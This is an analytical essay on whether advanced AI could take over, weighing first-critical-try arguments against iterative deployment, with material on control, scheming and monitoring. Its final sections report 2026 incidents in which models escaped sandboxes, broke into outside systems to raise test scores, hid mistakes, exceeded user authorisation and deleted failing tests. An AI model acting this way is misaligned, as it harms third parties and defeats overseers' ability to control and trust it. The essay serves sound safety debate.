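*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies because it could do its own research, improve its own code and copy itself at almost no cost. Its goal could be anything, even to make as many paperclips as possible. A system with that goal would resist any attempt to change the goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom thought such a system might become "unstoppably powerful", so its designers would have to give it human-friendly motives from the start. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days.

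MIRI adds that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, so a system could destroy humanity without any hostility towards people. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing nearly two hundred years of thinking in a week.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, objects that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he need only assume this trend will continue past the human level. That does not answer the point about experiments. MIRI comes closer. It concedes that a civilisation thinking ten thousand times faster would not develop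 technology ten thousand times faster, but it expects a superintelligence to plan carefully and run simulations, as the designers of space probes do, so that it needs few slow tests. Pinker's objection is a good reason to expect a slower takeover than MIRI describes, but it does not show that people could reverse one.

Another objection is that people would get warnings. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman argues that AI could cause harm short of extinction, and that people would then have a chance to stop it. Shapira doubts that anyone could shut down every AI company. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Korman to some extent, because it was serious and people recovered from it. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member who now wants a pause, is less reassured.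 According to the introduction to his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the agents in the break-in followed almost the same path that a takeover attempt would, and differed mainly in that they did not come to see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gives the most developed objection in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he calls one of the most misaligned people who ever lived. North Korea's arsenal, with its more than 50 nuclear bombs, might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger.

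Barak applies this to AI by measuring intelligence, very roughly, in computing power. Some people and AI systems will use that power to cause harm, and others will use it for defence. If defenders keep a large enough lead in computing power, he expects society to contain hostile AI much as it now contains criminals and rogue states. He accepts that the lead needed might change, but he thinks attacks become disproportionately harder as they get larger. Killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

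He also accepts that a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. His argument therefore requires several aligned superintelligences to defend people. If developers train all of them with similar methods, they may all have the same flaw. Yudkowsky also worries that superintelligences with different goals would make deals with one another and leave people out, because they could check each other's code and people could not. That worry is speculative, but Barak's argument does depend on aligned defenders, and he himself writes that researchers do not yet know how to make AI systems follow their specifications as reliably as high-stakes uses require. Whether his defence works depends largely on the third premise.

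The first premise has support well beyond MIRI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. His use of the term also covers outcomes short of extinction. In his 2026 lectures he describes a takeover as one in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one citizen trying to stop the US military.

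### Is there only one critical try?

Yudkowsky calls the problem in the second premise the "first critical try". A try is critical if the system is so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. One of his examples is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. He accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but a bad enough mistake with a system this strong would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks most of the danger comes from this, and that researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In a 2023 TIME essay, he called getting anything right on such a first try an extraordinary demand in science or engineering.

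A developer can copy many features of real use in a test, such as long tasks or access to real software, but cannot safely copy a real opportunity to take control, because offering one to a system able to use it would already be the critical try. MIRI compares staged testing to testing a candidate for high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same point by dividing AI development into a time before an AI could kill everyone and a time after. Engineers have to do alignment work in the first period that still holds in the second. Some models already notice when they are being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found OpenAI's Astra could do so about half the time.

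Researchers could try to produce the problems of later, stronger systems in weaker ones first. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

Christiano's main disagreement in 2022 was that Yudkowsky often moves between claiming that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second. Reviewers of the 2025 book, including Clara Collier in the magazine *Asterisk* and the philosopher William MacAskill, raised the related objection that its case for a single try relies on a sudden jump in AI ability.

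Yudkowsky argues that developing AI gradually would not remove the need to get it right the first time. In August 2025, in the online discussion of MIRI's essay, he compared the problem to a city raising a dragon that will grow strong enough to burn the city down. The citizens can get plenty of experience with the dragon while it is small, but at some point they have to rely on that experience with a dragon they cannot defeat, and they have to be right the first time. This is true whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow.

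Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that a difference in conditions does not show that the lessons will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that safety methods will stop working, a critic has to say which differences matter and why. Another participant said that a crash test is good evidence about a car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the one that crashed, but that no vacuum chamber fully reproduces the conditions a satellite meets in space.

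In answer, Yudkowsky supposed that two dozen things change between the safe and the dangerous conditions. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six that nobody has prepared for. How bad this is depends on how likely each surprise is to be harmless. If each of the six independently had a 90% chance of being harmless, the chance that all six were would be

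0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

or little better than a coin flip. At 99% each, it would be about 94%. Nobody knows the number of surprises or the odds, and the surprises may not be independent, but Yudkowsky's pessimism and Shlegeris's relative optimism can both follow from the same picture with different numbers.

Shlegeris thinks the most worrying difference is that the system might be working against its developers. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so developers would see the problem only when it was too late. He agrees it would be foolish to trust AIs with power just because they did not act against people when they lacked it. But he sees no particular reason why AIs should first become able to scheme only when they become able to take over. If they could scheme earlier, researchers could study scheming in systems that could not yet win, and he sees no reason why the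 methods they found should suddenly fail on systems that could.

The two sides also disagreed about how long such an intermediate period would last and how much it would help. Shlegeris estimated that three years with roughly human-level systems would make a takeover about three times less likely. A participant who had worked on MIRI's essay thought that people with plans for such a period were too confident about what it would look like. The essay claimed that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all. Critics pointed out that this was untrue of chess, mathematics and writing code, and another participant conceded that the claim was exaggerated but defended the essay's underlying point.

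Three years now looks optimistic. In 2022 Christiano stressed how much people could learn before the critical try, but he now thinks there may be very little time left to do so. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

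### Does alignment training carry over?

If the conditions will be new in the way the second premise describes, developers cannot train a system for them directly, because that would mean letting it attempt a takeover and then correcting it. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on that training generalising to the new ones.

Yudkowsky's main reason for doubt is that training a system on a goal does not put that goal inside it. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, but people mostly do not pursue that. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sweet and fatty food, and when technology changed their options they invented junk food and contraception. MIRI calls the problem of getting a particular goal into a system "inner alignment" and the problem of choosing the right goal "outer alignment". It considers inner alignment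 more fundamental because developers cannot yet reliably give a system even a badly chosen goal.

Yudkowsky also expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment. A false belief about how the world works leads to wrong predictions in many different situations, so training corrects it. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case. For example, an agent that stops when told to only because it has recognised a test gets a perfect score each time. In a situation unlike any in training, the agent may still be very good at achieving its goals, and it may not stop when told to.

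Critics of the comparison with evolution say that selection could act only on genes, which hold far less information than a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas developers adjust every parameter in response to what the model does. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that evolution is the only known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence, and that the resulting goals diverged from the original one. But one case is weak evidence for a confident prediction about a different process, and MIRI agrees that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

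There is also direct evidence that training carries over. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions that were almost all in English, and found that it often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code too. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's, so developers can learn something about them by testing safety methods now. He also thinks a model can follow detailed rules and, where they are unclear, do what ordinary people would find reasonable, without needing to derive good conduct from abstract principles. Today's language models are already fairly good at predicting what people would find reasonable.

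These are real successes, but none involved a system that could gain from behaving well only temporarily. A system can also be able to predict what people would find reasonable without acting on that prediction. Barak concedes that nobody yet knows how to make models comply reliably when someone is trying to mislead them.

The record since then includes failures too. In the 2025 discussion Yudkowsky pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet sometimes deleted failing tests when asked to fix code. Christiano helped to invent training on human feedback and had argued that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. In his November 2026 lectures he nonetheless argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He calls the fixes so far "promising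 but partial".

The same failures, though, support what Christiano said in 2022. Models cheated and lied while people could still catch them, which gave researchers a chance to work on the problem before it became fatal. Shlegeris thought that if developers refined their methods against cheating until they worked well, then scaled up slowly while the methods kept working, the methods would be fairly likely to hold for another tenfold increase in effective computing power. He was describing a careful developer under favourable conditions, and Yudkowsky replied that no such society exists.

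Yudkowsky goes much further than the third premise. He predicts that present methods will almost certainly fail, and MIRI adds that uncertainty about a superintelligence's goals is no comfort, just as not knowing which lottery ticket will win does not give any one ticket a 50% chance. Evidence that training often generalises well is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's prediction but a weaker reason to doubt the premise, because a developer who has seen a method work in nine different conditions still does not know whether it will fail in a tenth. Christiano's forecast is closer to the premise than to Yudkowsky's prediction. He thinks that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would bring roughly a 50% chance of a takeover, and he stresses that no model or set of past cases supports an exact figure.

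### Why would it take a theory?

MIRI says that a theory of intelligence could, in principle, relate how a superintelligence behaves in training to how it would behave once it had real power, but it thinks researchers are nowhere near having such a theory. It adds that people could test the theory only one time under the conditions that matter, when a much smarter system sees a genuine chance to take over.

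If having only one decisive test is a reason to distrust training methods, it is also a reason to distrust a theory, which is a problem for the understanding-first view. MIRI accepts this and concludes that a theory produced soon would have very little chance of working. It expects the research could take several generations, and says that nobody should build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves.

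A theory could justify more trust than a list of passed tests if it made precise predictions about many kinds of system, including some that researchers expected to behave differently, and explained why a real chance to take over would not change a system's behaviour. People would then have a reason to extend their conclusions to situations where a system has that chance. The reason could be wrong, but without it they would be assuming that systems will behave as they did in the tests.

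Yudkowsky's own demand is less specific than the fourth premise. He writes that he does not care what method anyone uses, as long as there is good reason to believe the system will not kill everyone. He imagines receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work, and thinks people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. As an example of such an idea he gives the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that weakens the training signal as it passes back through many layers. Researchers later popularised a much simpler function,

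f(x) = max(x, 0),

which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, and it worked far better.

Engineers could adopt this function without a deep theory because they could try it on many networks and see that it worked. Alignment may depend on equally simple methods, but if the second premise is true, nobody will be able to use trial and error to confirm that they work on the first system able to take over. A theory is the obvious substitute for those trials, although Yudkowsky leaves open whether there are others.

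Barak rejects the idea that safety requires understanding of this depth. People already hold corporations and complex software to specifications, regulations and contracts without fully understanding them. He suspects that the procedures inside AI systems are so messy that any account simple enough for people to follow would leave out too many cases. For safety, he would rather have a description that covers 99.999% of cases than one that researchers can understand.

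Barak's comparison works best for failures that people survive. Societies learned to regulate companies, and engineers learned to write reliable software, by correcting many mistakes. Barak himself notes that aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate by a factor of about a hundred, and that AI developers will not have that long. If a figure such as 99.999% comes from tests in safe conditions, it is an estimate for those conditions only.

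Explaining how existing models work would not meet the fourth premise either. Yudkowsky points out that developers could learn that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a stronger one that isn't. If they trained the system against the detector that found the plan, they would partly be training it to have plans that are harder to detect. The understanding he thinks is missing is closer to a theory of training.

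Instead of establishing that a system's goals are good, a developer could also try to make sure it cannot act on bad ones. Shlegeris thinks this kind of control is useful for systems around the human level. MIRI thinks it fails for a superintelligence, because people build these systems to have large effects on the world. A superintelligence buried underground without a network connection might be safe, MIRI argues, but it would be useless.

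If the argument is sound, it applies to every developer, and one company achieves little by waiting for a theory if others go ahead without one. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only provide more time, unless progress in both computer chips and AI methods stopped completely everywhere. MIRI now asks for roughly that, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence with tight control over what is needed to build it.

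### Could any amount of understanding be enough?

MIRI holds that people do not yet know how to build superintelligence safely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that they never will. In papers and in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he maintains that no amount of research will let people fully explain, predict or control a system much more intelligent than they are.

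He argues by contradiction that nobody can predict every decision a superintelligence would make. A person who could do so could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. On control, he imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or not, it fails to carry out the order, so no system can obey every possible command. He also cites general limits from computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property.

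These arguments rule out complete prediction and perfect obedience, but safety may not require either. People can predict that the best chess programs will beat a human player without being able to predict each move. In the same way, a developer might know that a system will not resist being switched off without knowing what else it will do. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent people from proving something about one program, particularly one designed to make the proof easy. Gross and colleagues produced such proofs for their small networks.

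Yampolskiy has another argument that does not depend on perfection. He argues that control over a superintelligence would have to last indefinitely, which he compares to perpetual motion. If the chance of a fatal failure were p in every year, the chance of surviving n years would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows, however small p is. For p = 1%, it is about 37% after a hundred years. But this assumes that the risk never falls. If people kept learning, or if a safe system helped to prevent unsafe ones from being built, p could shrink fast enough to keep the total risk small, though whether it would is an empirical question.

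Yudkowsky agrees with part of this. He thinks that if people can work out all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. But he says he is not claiming that alignment is impossible, even for human scientists. The difference matters for policy, because a ban that ends when the science is good enough makes sense on MIRI's view, but on Yampolskiy's view the ban would have to be permanent.

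### Deciding before the disputes are settled

Geoffrey Irving reaches a similar recommendation without relying on all four premises. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research nonprofit. In his TIME essay of 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and expects what people do over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. He does not claim the 50% figure is precise. It reflects how many of the most basic debates about AI safety remain open, and he believes they will stay open until it is too late to change course. People therefore have to act without knowing who is right, and he thinks they should pause AI development now.

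Irving does not think a system would need godlike powers to kill everyone. According to Newsroom America's summary of the essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), he lists four skills: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He thinks these are very close to the skills AI companies deliberately train for.

He had explained one reason for his uncertainty in an interview that June, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. While models are below the human level, people can usually tell whether their work is good and correct their mistakes. Above that level, he expects models to determine more and more of the feedback that developers use to train the next generation. He thinks the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. This supports the third premise without appealing to evolution, because on his account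 present training depends on people's ability to judge the work, and he expects developers to lose that ability at about the level where the danger becomes serious.

MIRI's objection about lottery tickets could be raised against Irving's 50%, since the two sides of an unresolved debate need not be equally likely to be right. MIRI would put the risk higher for this reason, and someone who shares Korman's or Barak's view would put it lower. The case for a pause doesn't depend on the exact number, but the risk must be large enough to justify one.

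The value of a pause also depends on what people would do with the time. If only more powerful systems can settle the central debates, a pause would postpone the decision without making it better informed. Christiano wants to use the time for work on security and alignment, and he favours pausing now partly because he thinks slowing down later would be much harder. In the middle of a rapid acceleration, a company that held back a very powerful system for safety reasons might have it stolen, and the people assessing risk might not notice a problem in time. Better security does not require a more capable model, and researchers can do at least some of the alignment work on the models they already have.

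## Can systems be understood by building and releasing them step by step?

Whether a pause would help depends partly on how much researchers can learn without stronger systems. People who hold the iterative view expect researchers would learn little. They argue that theory goes wrong when nobody can test it on a real system, that each system is similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the failures of 2026 are relevant to all three.

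### Theory without a system to study

Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that researchers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. There are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to sort through by thought alone, so theorists are likely to work on problems that never arise and miss some that do. The company's founders had found AI progress hard to predict themselves. In 2019 they thought AI might get stuck on logical reasoning or on combining text with images, but by 2023 it had got past both.

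This is a reason to run experiments, but researchers could run them on small models. Anthropic gave several reasons for using the largest. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near the human level, for example because weaker ones cannot deceive people. Some safety methods work only with a capable model. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, and if large models are very dangerous, probably only experiments on large models can prove it. Anthropic accepted that this put it in an awkward position, since building frontier models to study them may hasten the arrival of the systems it worries about.

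In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) applied similar reasoning to safety rules. He thought research could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI's risks. In the meantime, companies could publish rough commitments, such as a promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and revise them as they do their products. He warned against confusing such rules with risk management in an older industry like nuclear power, because the early versions would often lack a full justification. He wanted critics to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it ever resolves the questions it lists as open.

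MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written by one researcher who does not claim to speak for the whole institute, replies that scientists can also test theories against what they have already observed. Its example is the principle that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. The evidence is the last 50,000 years of life on Earth, in which many large animals died out around the time people arrived. Building a superintelligence and competing with it would test the principle further, but nobody has to run an experiment they expect to kill them.

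That is a good answer to anyone who says that only frontier models can provide evidence about danger, but a weaker one to Anthropic, which wants to know how to make a system safe. An engineer can't learn how to train an agent that stops when told to by studying the extinction of the mammoths. A general principle can justify refusing to build something, but it may not give us the knowledge needed to build it well, which is why MIRI expects the science to take so long.

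The MIRI researcher also compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 oil company advertisement, both of which stressed how much scientists did not yet know. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI says openly that AI could do irrecoverable harm. But the researcher's underlying complaint is that a company that thinks its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't, and that saying "we will learn as we go" does not show this.

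### Does each system resemble the next?

Building and releasing systems step by step works only if the lessons from one system still apply to later ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the clearest argument for why they might. The company once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to transforming the world. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and so believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It noted that whether people saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety or a chance to learn depended on which of these views they held.

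The argument depends on what "continuous" means. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Google DeepMind's safety researchers, defines "approximate continuity" to mean that general AI ability makes no large jumps as long as the inputs to it, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. This does not rule out large jumps over a short period of calendar time. If AI systems start to do much of the research, the inputs could grow very quickly, and progress that was continuous by this definition could still be too fast for people to follow.

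The researcher at MIRI argues against OpenAI that progress can be predictable without being manageable. Forecasters call progress continuous when new results fall on the line they would have drawn through the old ones, but that line can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, which the MIRI researcher takes to mean centuries of change within a few years. This reading is a little stronger than the text, since OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years, but the general point holds without it.

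A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a developer needs L months to notice a failure, work out its cause and build a remedy into the next training run, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every D months. By the time the remedy is ready, it has to work on models that can complete tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long. If L is eight months, the factor is about 2.2 at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, and 4 at the more recent rate of about four months. Both trends are perfectly smooth. The eight months are only an assumption, but the faster the trend, the more each remedy has to stretch.

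Behaviour can also change abruptly even when ability grows gradually. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz accepts that AI will not go from useless to self-improving overnight, but he expects existing precautions to stop working at certain points. He thinks these points are quite likely to come just as failures become much more dangerous, because greater ability causes both. For example, an agent that always fails to get past a security barrier may need only slightly more skill to succeed.

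The iterative case is in some tension with itself. One of Anthropic's reasons for studying frontier models was that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change in sudden, unpredictable ways. If researchers can't learn enough about large models from small ones, they may not learn enough about superintelligence from today's large models. Taking small steps partly solves this problem, because a lesson has to hold only until the next model, when researchers can check it again. But checking helps only if failures are visible. Anthropic warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of trouble could be sudden and hard to spot.

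OpenAI has made similar admissions. In the 2025 document, it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. In 2023, as the MIRI researcher points out, the company wrote that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence because of the limits of human supervision, which is much the same reason Irving gives. In its plan from the same year, OpenAI said that even a transition that began slowly would probably go quite fast in its final stages. So the company's case for continuity is strongest for the next model or two, and it has conceded much of the doubt about the systems that worry MIRI most.

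### The argument over GPT-2

OpenAI's main example of the older, more cautious approach is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it announced in February 2019. The company feared malicious use and at first published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. The 2025 document presents this approach as outsized caution that makes sense only if people expect a sudden jump to AGI.

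Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of rewriting history. He said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which made the release an early case of iterative deployment, and that nobody's reasoning at the time had depended on a sudden jump. He also worried that OpenAI seemed to conclude that caution requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, because developers would then keep releasing models until they had that evidence.

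Mowshowitz adds that critics in 2019 had demanded that the full model be released at once for anyone to download. A developer cannot recall a model after releasing it that way. OpenAI released small versions first, so it could check whether its fears were justified while it could still stop. Nothing bad happened, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

The sequence of releases supports Brundage's description. Whether the delay was worthwhile is a separate question that depends on how likely serious misuse seemed in early 2019 and what was lost by waiting nine months. One harmless outcome is weak evidence about either. If developers treat every harmless release as proof that they were too careful, they will become steadily less careful until a release goes badly. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment at present, but only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

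### Gradual release and the public

Some of the benefits of gradual release do not depend on learning how to align a model. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence. The company had planned to build superintelligence without first selling weaker products, which would let it avoid the compromises of a competitive market. When Patel asked whether this was still the plan, Sutskever said "Maybe." He now gave more weight to releasing AI incrementally and in advance, though he hedged about how much this would change what his company did.

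His reason was that people, including most of those who work on AI, find future AI very hard to imagine, and that seeing a powerful system affects them far more than reading an essay about one. He predicted that as AI came to feel more powerful, companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety, competitors would start working together on it, and governments and the public would want to act. He also said that any plan, even one that went straight to superintelligence, would include gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

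Patel could not think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about it. He argued that aircraft crash less often than they used to, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever's reason for gradual release is that it shows people what AI can do. A supporter of the understanding-first view could accept this reason, since seeing what AI can do may help persuade people to stop building it.

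Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give another reason to expect time for adjustment in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because organisations change slowly and demand reliability where mistakes are costly. They argue that society can therefore learn from failures as they occur, and should focus on its ability to withstand and recover from them. The argument holds even if laboratory progress is rapid, provided that a powerful model does little harm before people adopt it. The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on that condition, because the more capable of the two models involved had not yet been released.

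Releasing a system can also shorten the time available to understand more advanced ones. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were a rush of interest and investment in language models and far more money and attention for OpenAI, whatever people learned about safety from it. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it right away. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, so it could study a large model for a time without adding to the public race.

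### Which safety methods needed large models?

If the iterative view is right, researchers should have found important safety methods that they could not have developed without large models. Constitutional AI and debate are good examples. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, which works only if the model can judge text well. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge an answer they could not have checked alone. Anthropic lists both as methods that work only on large models. OpenAI adds that AI-written criticisms have helped people notice flaws in a model's work, and that it has used the reasoning ability of o1, its first model trained to think at length, to improve that model's own alignment. Pachocki's example of monitoring a chain of thought is another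 such method.

But the ideas often came earlier. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated training on human feedback in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when no model could argue a case in ordinary language, and tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. Work with large models later showed which of these ideas were useful in practice and at what scale. Once training on human feedback worked for language models, it also made further methods possible. Anthropic says it could not have developed Constitutional AI without that earlier method.

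The evidence from interpretability is mixed. Researchers got their most exact results, including the proofs by Gross and colleagues, from tiny networks, but they needed a frontier model to find that a model could behave worse when they suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The overall record is also hard to use as a comparison, because most of the money and staff went into large models. Nobody knows what researchers would have discovered if companies had spent as much on theory and small systems.

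Nearly all these methods required building a large model, but few required releasing it. Public use teaches developers other things, such as what people ask of a model and how they misuse it. Constitutional AI and debate therefore help to justify the building part of iterative deployment, but not the release.

### What went wrong in 2026

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's staff were using an unreleased model that could work on its own for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model also kept trying to break out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, and often succeeded. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the company took the model offline to build new safeguards, even though staff liked it and losing it slowed their work. OpenAI published an account of this on 20 July.

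A day later OpenAI disclosed the more serious incident at Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both adjusted to refuse fewer such tasks. Agents running these models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get data that might raise their scores. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that the authorities had a report of the attack before either company understood what was happening.

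Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to reports that the models had "gone rogue". OpenAI had told them to score as well as possible on a hacking test and given them the tools to do so. She thought people were confusing autonomy with a badly designed reward and the known weaknesses of sandboxes. She may well be right about the cause, and her account makes the incident look more like an ordinary engineering failure, which developers might know how to fix. But many alignment researchers fear badly designed rewards, and OpenAI learned of the consequences only after another company had suffered them.

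On 30 July Anthropic disclosed something similar. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected, that the company had set up the tests incorrectly, and that the earliest was from April.

OpenAI then slowed its own work. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that the coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company isolated its research systems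 more strictly and began to monitor far more of its models' use of software tools. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring increased the computing needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%.

More failures came to light in September. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes six cases that OpenAI published on the 16th. The models' behaviour included hiding mistakes from users and leaving instructions for later versions of themselves. OpenAI had found these cases itself, but it acknowledged some others only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken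 over a disused German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the takeover because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

Some failures also seem to have gone unnoticed for a long time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that, during a test in October 2025, uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered what appears to be the same case on 25 May 2026. If it is, more than seven months passed before anyone could learn from it. At the recent rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have grown almost fourfold in that time.

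On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to block its access to the internet. This time the company's own monitoring raised the alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that it did so within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that an automatic shutdown failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand after about two and a half hours. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

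OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model fell slightly short in staying within what users had authorised and in reporting to them what work it had done. She described a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models, but a more persistent model may also exceed a limit that its user meant to set. Of the problems in these months, this one best fits the iterative ideal, because OpenAI found a fault before release, judged the model against a standard and withheld it.

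### Did the lessons carry over?

OpenAI clearly got better at noticing trouble. In July, Hugging Face had to discover the attack itself, while in September OpenAI had an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned a new event.

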